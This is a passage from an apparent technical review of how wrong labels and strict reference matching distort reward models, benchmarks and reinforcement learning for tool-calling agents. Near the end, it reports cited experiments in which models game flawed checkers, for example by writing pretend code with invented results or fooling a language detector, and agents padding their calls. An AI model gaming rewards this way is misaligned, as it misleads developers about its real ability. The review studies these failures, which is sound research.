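Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which a and b can differ from one item to the next.

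Wrong labels don't change the order of the calls if both rates are the same for every call and a + b is below 1, as in a ranking of agents. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.15, for example, true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 become 0.77 and 0.44.

The order can change when the error rates depend on the call. Suppose many users ask for the weather in Fahrenheit, and the tool accepts either "fahrenheit" or "F". Annotators forgot the unit in 30 percent of the labels and wrote "fahrenheit" in the other 70 percent. They also listed "F" in only 10 percent.

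| Agent's call | Is it correct? | How often the labels pass it | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `units="fahrenheit"` | Yes | 70% | 0.7 |
| No unit | No | 30% | 0.3 |
| `units="F"` | Yes | 10% | 0.1 |

The reward model now scores a call that ignores the user's request higher than one that fulfils it. More data of the same kind won't fix this, because even a perfect learner with unlimited examples would reach the same scores.

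Menon and colleagues show that the order survives uneven error rates if, roughly, errors are most common where the right answer is truly uncertain and become rarer as it becomes clearer. They also need a condition on the difference between the two error rates. This pattern is plausible for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases, but it doesn't fit reference matching, which can often make errors even where the right answer is clear. For example, there is nothing uncertain about `units="F"`, but it fails nine times in ten because of how it is written.

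Because the matching rule is fixed and annotators share habits, matching errors also tend to fall on the same kinds of correct call, such as those that spell out a default value, reword a message or use a different tool to the same effect. These features are visible in the call, so a reward model can learn to penalise them. It would have no such feature to learn if the errors were random.

### Wrong preferences between two calls

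Both ToolRMs learn from pairs, where an error can reverse the preference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the corresponding formula. If the true probability that the first response is better is p, and a share ε of the labels are flipped, the learned preference is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.10, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The difference between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. The better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels for such pairs are flipped.

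Xu, Ye and colleagues let ε vary from pair to pair. They estimate it from features such as response length, then build it into the training loss so that the model can recover the true preference. A similar method might work for tool calls, using features such as whether two calls differ only by a default value.

But many matching errors record a preference where none exists, rather than flipping a real one. When the gold call and the rejected call are both correct, the true preference is 0.5. Random flips would leave it there because each call would win half the time, but with reference matching the gold call always wins. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the annotators' way of writing calls even where it makes no difference to the user.

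### Tests made from the same kind of label

Both teams derived a test for reward models from BFCL. IBM's FC-RewardBench has 1,500 single-turn requests, each with the gold call and one call that failed to match it. A reward model passes if it scores the gold call higher. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues report that the rejected calls include 650 with a wrong parameter value, 403 with a wrong function name, 245 with the wrong number of calls and 78 that omit an optional parameter. Many of these are real mistakes, like a call that sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6. But a synonym that the gold call doesn't list would also count as a wrong value, and a different but suitable tool would count as a wrong name, so we can't tell from these categories how many rejected calls were acceptable.

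Pairs with wrong labels favour a reward model that shares the annotators' habits. Suppose that both calls are correct in 50 of 1,000 pairs. A perfect judge must guess on those 50 and scores about 97.5 percent, while a model that has also learned to prefer the annotators' wording can score 100. If instead the gold call is wrong in those 50 pairs and the rejected one is right, the perfect judge scores 95 percent, and a model that repeats the annotators' mistakes can score 100.

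Errors spread evenly over all items would do less harm. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) examines whether noisy labels change which of several scoring models looks best. When error rates are constant, noisy labels don't change how the models rank by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Under some other common measures, the ranking can change even when error rates are constant.

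Li, Tu and colleagues considered FC-RewardBench too easy, partly because its rejected calls come from weak models. Two versions of a model with half a billion parameters wrote 46 percent of them. Their test, TRBench-BFCL, has 2,983 pairs from 1,397 tasks, some of them multi-turn. Its rejected responses come from seven strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Stronger models make more convincing mistakes, but a smaller share of their rejected calls are mistakes. Suppose a matcher rejects every incorrect call and 3 percent of correct ones. If a weak model is right half the time, the matcher rejects 50 incorrect calls and 1.5 correct ones per hundred, so about 3 percent of the rejected calls are correct. If a strong model is right 95 percent of the time, the matcher rejects 5 incorrect calls and 2.85 correct ones, so about 36 percent of the rejected calls are correct. Harder negatives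 from stronger models therefore need more human checking, in both tests and training data.

Li, Tu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a reward model, which raised its accuracy on TRBench-BFCL from 57.6 to 71.9 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet, without this training, scored 64.2 percent. Some of the gain, but probably not all of it, could come from better imitation of annotators. On the multi-turn tasks, which BFCL judges by states and returned results, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 52.1 percent. The researchers take this as evidence of real analytical ability. It is their best evidence, though the gold calls still define the right answer.

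Neither team trained on BFCL, so memorised answers don't explain the results. But the gold calls in both the training sets and the tests are written in the form their annotators preferred, and all the annotators may share some habits, such as leaving out default values.

The same problem limits another of IBM's results. Across 11 reward models, FC-RewardBench scores correlated closely with how well the models selected calls on five other benchmarks, averaging 0.84. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues conclude that their test is a reliable substitute for more resource-intensive evaluations. But those five benchmarks counted a selected answer as correct only if it exactly matched the gold sequence. The correlation shows that one test based on matching predicts others, but it doesn't establish that the selected calls work.

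Training and testing are linked even more closely in *MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a reward model for phone agents from the manufacturer Honor, because the same pipeline produced both sets of labels. An agent's action counts as correct if it has the same type as the recorded action, lands on a valid element and enters suitable text. Any violation makes it a "hard negative". On the hard cases, the reward model agreed with the labels 68.0 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 33.5 percent. Agreement with the labels can't show whether GPT-4o was too lenient or some of the actions were reasonable alternatives, like many of the mismatches that Röder and colleagues found on Mind2Web.

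Li, Cao and colleagues also trained their reward model to be cautious about accepting actions, because accepted actions go into the agent's training data. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with the label, lost 0.5 for accepting an action labelled incorrect and lost 0.2 for rejecting one labelled correct. To earn the most points, it should accept an action only if the chance of a "correct" label is above 56 percent. It would then reject even a kind of action that is always correct if more than 44 percent of the labels for it were "incorrect".

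This problem can also occur without a learned reward model. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses the same matching function for the training reward and the test results, so a correct call that the function rejects counts against the agent in both.

### Choosing the best of several calls

In best-of-N sampling, an agent answers the same request N times and a reward model selects the answer with the highest score. This can magnify a wrong preference. Suppose an agent writes `units="F"` in 95 percent of its answers to the Fahrenheit request and forgets the unit in the other 5 percent. A single answer is right 95 percent of the time. But the reward model from the example prefers the call without a unit, so it selects a correct answer only if all N are correct:

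| Answers to choose from | Chance of selecting a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 32 | 19% |

A majority vote would almost always choose correctly here, and the reward model would too if at least one answer used "fahrenheit", the form it scores highest. The reward model is therefore most likely to choose wrongly when the agent never writes the call the way the annotators did.

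Best-of-N with a reward model often improves scores a great deal. When Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues used their largest reward model to choose from 32 answers by Qwen3-0.6B, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 64.4 percent. That slightly beat Qwen3-32B, a model over 50 times as large, which scored 63.8 percent with a single answer. Small models make many obvious errors, such as malformed calls, and a reward model can detect those without having been trained on perfect labels.

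On BFCL, selection by the same reward model raised both reported AST-matching scores for all nine agents. The multi-turn score, which isn't based on matching, rose for the five Qwen3 agents but fell for the four xLAM agents. With Llama-xLAM-2-8B, for example, the matching scores rose by 3.4 and 4.7 points while the multi-turn score fell from 67.0 to 61.6 percent. A reward model that had learned to recognise matching calls rather than successful ones could produce this pattern, but so could one that is worse at judging long conversations. The gains for Qwen3 are also evidence against a general conflict between matching and success.

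The reward model was also biased towards making a call when none was suitable. Using it to select responses reduced Qwen3-1.7B's total errors on BFCL's single-turn tasks from 742 to 573, but raised its errors on irrelevance tasks from 185 to 210. A likely cause is the mix of training data, which can bias a reward model even if every label is right. Requests that the agent couldn't fulfil made up less than 6 percent of the examples.

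Qwen's ToolRM produced smaller gains on ACEBench, another tool-calling benchmark. Using it to choose among a four-billion-parameter agent's answers raised accuracy by 3.2 points over a single answer. With 16 answers to choose from, it beat the same judge without the special training by only 1.3 points, so the judge could have provided much of the benefit without the matched labels.

### What happens when researchers change the labels

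The reversal in the Fahrenheit example is an inference from the mathematics and from how matching works, and neither ToolRM paper tests for it. Researchers have measured the damage from corrupting labels for chat responses and, less clearly, the benefit of cleaning data for tool calls.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes on human preferences between chat responses, after flipping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. With 10 percent flipped, accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair fell by only 0.9 points, too little for most quality checks to detect. The average score difference between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when about 16 percent of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

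Wu found that flipping 30 percent of the labels left most of the signal intact when the flipped pairs were those with the clearest difference, but nearly destroyed it when they were the closest pairs. Errors from reference matching may resemble the second case, because a gold call and a correct variant of it are about as close as two responses can be. This is again an inference, since the experiment contained no tool calls.

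Wu also measured the effect on best-of-N, using up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The selected responses were judged by an independent reward model trained on the original labels, which are themselves imperfect. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was gone at 50 percent. But the scores that the corrupted reward models gave the selected responses kept rising with N, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

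Even random labels don't always produce random scores. In Wu's experiment, scores depended more on response length as the labels got worse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model's score on the standard test RewardBench fell from 84.3 percent with the original labels to 53.2 percent, close to guessing, with completely random ones.

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) come closest to cleaning up the matching for tool calls in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained an agent on τ-bench's airline tasks by rewarding it directly for matching gold actions, without a reward model. They then changed the comparison to ignore field order, treat "123" and 123 as equal and drop empty values. According to the paper, this removed 23.5 percent of the "false positives", although its examples are equivalent calls that a strict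 comparison would wrongly reject.

The agent with this fix passed 68.0 percent of τ²-bench's airline tasks, up from 62.0 percent for the previous version. But Modecrua and colleagues also changed the prompt and trained for 430 steps instead of 60, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison rule alone.

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM used their reward model to remove doubtful training examples. They had it score 16,000 examples from datasets it hadn't been trained on, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the higher-scoring half. The resulting model averaged 62.5 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 percent after training on all the examples and 58.4 percent after training on a random half. Most of the 1.5-point gain over the full set came from the two parts of the API-Bank benchmark, while the NexusRaven score fell by 3.5 points. They don't report how many of the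 discarded examples had wrong labels. The filter may have removed errors, or correct calls written in a style that the reward model had learned to score low.

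## What happens when agreement with the gold action is itself the reward?

A developer can use the matching rule instead of a reward model to compute rewards. The agent answers each request several times, a program compares each answer with the gold call, and training makes the matching answers more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although the program verifies only that an answer agrees with a label.

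Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, used a strict version of this reward at NVIDIA to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The training data was nearly 70,000 examples from two public datasets, xLAM and ToolACE. The agent has to write its reasoning and then its call, each inside the right tags. It earns 1 if the format is right and the call has the same function name, arguments and values as the gold call, in any order, and 0 otherwise. The researchers describe this as a test of "functional correctness", but they never run the calls. The San Francisco weather call with the added `units="celsius"` would earn 0.

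The trained models averaged 84.8 and 86.0 percent on BFCL's single-turn tasks, compared with 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. BFCL grades these tasks by AST matching, so it measures much the same skill that training rewards, though its lists of accepted values allow more answers than a single gold call does.

### One update with eight attempts

Zhang and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as did most of the researchers in this section. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same request. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

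Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. An attempt's effect therefore depends on how it compares with the others in its group.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the weather request. Two match the gold call, two are correct but add the default unit, and four name the wrong city. With an all-or-nothing matching reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two matching attempts 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and the other six, including the two correct ones, −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

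| Attempts | Advantage with true verdicts | Advantage with matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 that match the gold call | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct calls with the default unit | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 calls with the wrong city | −1 | −0.58 |

The update discourages naming the unit as strongly as naming the wrong city. A matcher rejects the same kind of call every time, so the agent gradually stops making it. That doesn't matter for a default unit, but it matters more if the gold call is `cancel_order` and the agent usually looks up the order first, because the reward then trains it to skip a sensible precaution. Rejecting correct calls at random would do little lasting harm. The four correct attempts still average +0.58 and the four wrong ones −0.58, so correct calls would still become more common, but more slowly.

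A wrong gold call can do more damage. Suppose the user asked for Fahrenheit, but the annotator forgot to include the unit. Seven of the agent's eight attempts request Fahrenheit, and one omits the unit and so matches the gold call. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the wrong attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the correct ones get −0.38 each. When k of the eight attempts match, each match gets √((8 − k)/k), so a wrong attempt is reinforced most strongly when the agent rarely makes that mistake.

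If no attempt matches, all the rewards are 0 and so are all the advantages. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent therefore learns nothing false from a wrong label it never reproduces, though the attempts waste computing time. It also learns nothing from eight correct answers that all differ from a correct gold call. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on errors in such rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verdicts are right.

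Supervised fine-tuning lacks this protection because it trains the agent to reproduce the gold call directly, so it teaches a wrong call even if the agent would never have written it. Studies disagree on which method works better. Zhang and colleagues got 83.2 percent on BFCL with reinforcement learning and 82.7 percent with fine-tuning on the same 5,518 examples. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, fine-tuning gave the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons in which the training and test examples came from the same dataset. Neither result shows which method works better when labels are wrong, because both studies also graded their tests by matching.

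### All or nothing, or partial credit?

Partial credit would let an agent learn from groups without an exact match. *STAR* (2026) argues for giving it to calls that work but omit an optional argument or differ trivially in format, which an all-or-nothing reward scores as 0. *Tool-R0* (2026) gives separate credit for the function name, the argument names and the values, and ignores differences in whitespace and number format.

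Zhang and colleagues found that partial credit made their smaller model worse. Giving 0.2 for the right format lowered its BFCL average from 84.8 to 83.7 percent, and giving another 0.2 for the right function name lowered it to 82.6. They suspect that the model learned to collect the easy points without getting the whole call right. But they gave no credit for partly correct arguments, so their test doesn't show whether that would also hurt.

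Liu, Yin and colleagues reported the opposite in *MATCH* (September 2026). Their staged reward gives an attempt 0.4 for the right function, another 0.3 if the argument names are exactly right, and the last 0.3 if all the values are right too. An attempt with the wrong function gets nothing for its arguments. A small separate reward covers format. Replacing the staged reward with an all-or-nothing one lowered accuracy from 72.2 to 64.8 percent on API-Bank, another tool-calling benchmark, and from 62.9 to 57.4 percent on BFCL.

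The difference in scale may explain part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 examples and only four attempts per request, so with an all-or-nothing reward, often none of the four would have matched and the model would have had nothing to learn from. Chance may also explain part of it. When Liu and colleagues changed their weights from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to nearly equal thirds, the API-Bank score fell by 2.7 points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change. The one- and two-point differences that Zhang and colleagues found may also be due to chance.

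Partial credit can also make matching errors worse. Under the *MATCH* reward, the weather call with the added unit scores 0.4, because its set of argument names differs from the gold call's (unless the method's normalisation step removes default values). A call that asks for San Jose instead of San Francisco has the right argument names and scores 0.7. In a group with two of each and no exact match, the wrong-city calls get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones get −1. With an all-or-nothing reward, the agent would learn nothing from this group, which is better than learning to ask about the wrong city.

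Designers also have to decide how the reward should treat extra calls. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, one version of the reward gave credit for covering the gold calls and did not penalize others. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the gold answers, and in 97 percent of episodes it reached its call limit without answering. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) saw small models add calls as a hedge when the penalty was mild.

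A penalty solves this problem but also punishes harmless lookups. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some slack before its penalty applies, which is a reasonable compromise. Its reward still depends on covering the steps of a gold workflow, even though the tools run live. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* also penalises extra arguments, which would include a default value that the agent states explicitly.

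Liu and colleagues also used the rewards to choose training examples. An example counts as difficult if the agent gets a low reward on it, and each epoch includes examples of roughly average difficulty plus some of the hardest. An example with a wrong gold call that the agent never matches will count as very difficult, so this method could select it repeatedly. Qwen's ToolRM team discarded similar cases as probably faulty. But leaving out the hardest examples lowered accuracy on one part of API-Bank from 62.6 to 43.5 percent, so many of them must have been useful for training.

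### Rewarding each action or only the end state

In a long conversation, a single reward at the end doesn't show which turn deserved it. In their April 2026 study of τ-bench's airline tasks, Modecrua and colleagues therefore rewarded each turn as well as the final database. They chose the initial values by intuition, then examined 5,952 training runs to see which kinds of action were associated with success. The table shows the percentages they report and how they changed the rewards.

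| Kind of action | Passing runs | Failing runs | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a gold action | 68.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 54.2 | 45.8 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more |
| Lookup | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0 | 88.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The table's rows don't seem to measure the same thing. The paper describes the percentages as frequencies in passing and failing runs, but three of the pairs add up to about 100, which suggests they are shares of all such actions. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 98.5 percent of the other database changes occur in failing runs, which doesn't fit the 1.0 and 2.6 in the table. The broad pattern is still plausible, with exact matches more common in passing runs, errors more common in failing runs, and lookups equally common in both.

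Part of that pattern is circular, because the gold actions also determine the correct final database. An agent that copies them will tend to pass. If a gold action is wrong, copying it earns both the turn reward and the result reward, so calibrating one against the other can't reveal the mistake. The new penalty for other database changes can also fall on a correct action that the annotator left out of the gold actions.

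The researchers also loosened the comparison of arguments. They report that this removed 23.5 percent of "false positives", but these must be false negatives in the usual sense, because a looser comparison can only turn rejections into matches. A looser comparison could also create a false positive, for instance by dropping an empty value that an agent sent to clear a field. The paper doesn't give the counts behind the percentage.

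The headline results on τ²-bench's airline tasks, in percent, were:

| Reward during training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| End state only | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Each action, values set by intuition | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Each action, calibrated values | 66.7 | 69.5 |

Rewarding only the end state beat the uncalibrated rewards for gold actions by 7 points on the smaller model and 14 on the larger. This is not good evidence against rewarding each match, because other things changed too. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70 percent of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate and only 5 percent to rewards that pushed actions in the wrong direction.

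The calibrated rewards beat the end-state reward by about two points. With 50 tasks and four attempts at each, the standard error of a single score is at least three points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The 66.7 percent is also the top of a range that starts at 59.1 percent, which is below the untrained model's score.

The paper describes the training and test tasks as separate, which is hard to reconcile with the Amazon audit's finding that τ²-bench had reused τ-bench's airline tasks. If the sets overlap, some of the gain may come from training on the test tasks, including those with wrong labels.

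In principle, an end-state reward should avoid the problem in the eight-attempt example whenever the task changes something, but it doesn't guarantee that training will improve the model. With ordinary GRPO and the same end-state reward, the larger model fell from 58.0 to 54.0 percent after 480 steps. The 68.0 percent result came from a variant called MT-GRPO after only 60 steps.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards

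Most controlled experiments on wrong rewards use math problems, and their results appear to conflict. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that such results make training look more robust to wrong labels than it is. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions whose gold answers were all wrong, and it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers. An earlier experiment had put the drop at less than 5 percent, but when Zhu and Kang re-checked its supposedly wrong answers, they excluded 16.4 percent because they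 were correct. Matching had rejected some of these because the key listed only one of several right answers, and others because the checker didn't recognise an equivalent form.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between the two findings to the kind of error. Random reversals favour no particular answer, so they mostly weaken the signal. The wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily produce them again. It earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones.

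Wrong gold tool calls probably vary in how easy they are for an agent to reproduce. An agent may well omit a unit, as the annotator did, and training will then reinforce the mistake. It is much less likely to exchange a product for itself, as some τ-bench labels require, so those labels should mostly be wasted.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested checker errors that depend on how an answer looks, which makes their experiment the closest to reference matching. They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and ended up about as accurate as with the perfect checker. When it rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive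 English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the OLMo model learned to write pretend code followed by an invented result. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" only stopped progress early, since the model could add that word to a sound calculation. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would occur.

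Strict matching mostly produces false negatives, so on this evidence its main harm should be a delay while the agent learns to write calls as the annotators did. But this assumes that the agent can express the right behaviour in a form the matcher accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, the model can't learn anything in that domain. Similarly, if asking the user a question never matches the gold label, the agent can't learn to ask when it should.

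Naturally occurring false negatives also seem to do lasting harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV, a small model that re-checks answers a rule has rejected, raised accuracy after mathematics training by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

These experiments don't closely resemble the training of tool-using agents. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders for agentic tasks, but no experiments on how those graders' errors affect training.

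### Are 2,400 clean examples better than 31,000 noisy ones?

Magma-R1, the phone agent that Leung and colleagues released with AndroidControl-Curated, seems to support training on clean labels. It has about 3 billion parameters, and they trained it on 2,400 samples from their corrected benchmark for about $60. InfiGUI-R1's training used more than 31,000 samples with the original labels. Magma-R1 beat InfiGUI-R1 by 4.6 points on the corrected test but trailed it by 1.4 points on the original test.

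The labels were not the only difference between the two agents. Leung and colleagues also gave Magma-R1 a new reward for clicks and showed it a more balanced mix of actions, with more typing and scrolling. If g is the recorded click and c the centre of the area the agent predicts, the reward is

exp(−‖c − g‖² / 2σ²).

The reward falls smoothly with distance from the exact point the annotator clicked, to 0.61 at σ and 0.14 at 2σ, so the agent can learn from near misses. This also favors clicks closer to that point, although the same paper argues that any click inside the element should count as correct in a test.

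No experiment in the paper separates these changes. To separate them, Leung and colleagues could have trained Magma-R1 again on the original versions of the same 2,400 samples, with the same reward and mix of actions. It also isn't certain which labels they used. According to the text, the samples came from the corrected benchmark, but the published algorithm draws them from the original data.

The change in ranking between the two tests has at least two explanations. Magma-R1 may have learned better behaviour that the original labels wrongly penalised, or it may have learned the habits of the people and the language model that corrected the labels, just as InfiGUI-R1 learned those of the original annotators. The result shows that a small dataset can be enough to train a competitive phone agent, but not that clean labels were the reason the agent performed well.

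Zhu and Kang tested how label errors affect training on database queries. They took 600 training questions from BIRD, found faults in 372, and trained five models with the same reward, once on the original set and once on the corrected one. The models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate than those trained on the corrected labels. Another team, Arcwise, had corrected the test questions, which makes it less likely that the difference came from learning one team's habits. A version of GRPO designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not reliably help.

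The reward in this experiment compared what the queries returned, not their wording, but that did not protect the models from wrong gold queries.
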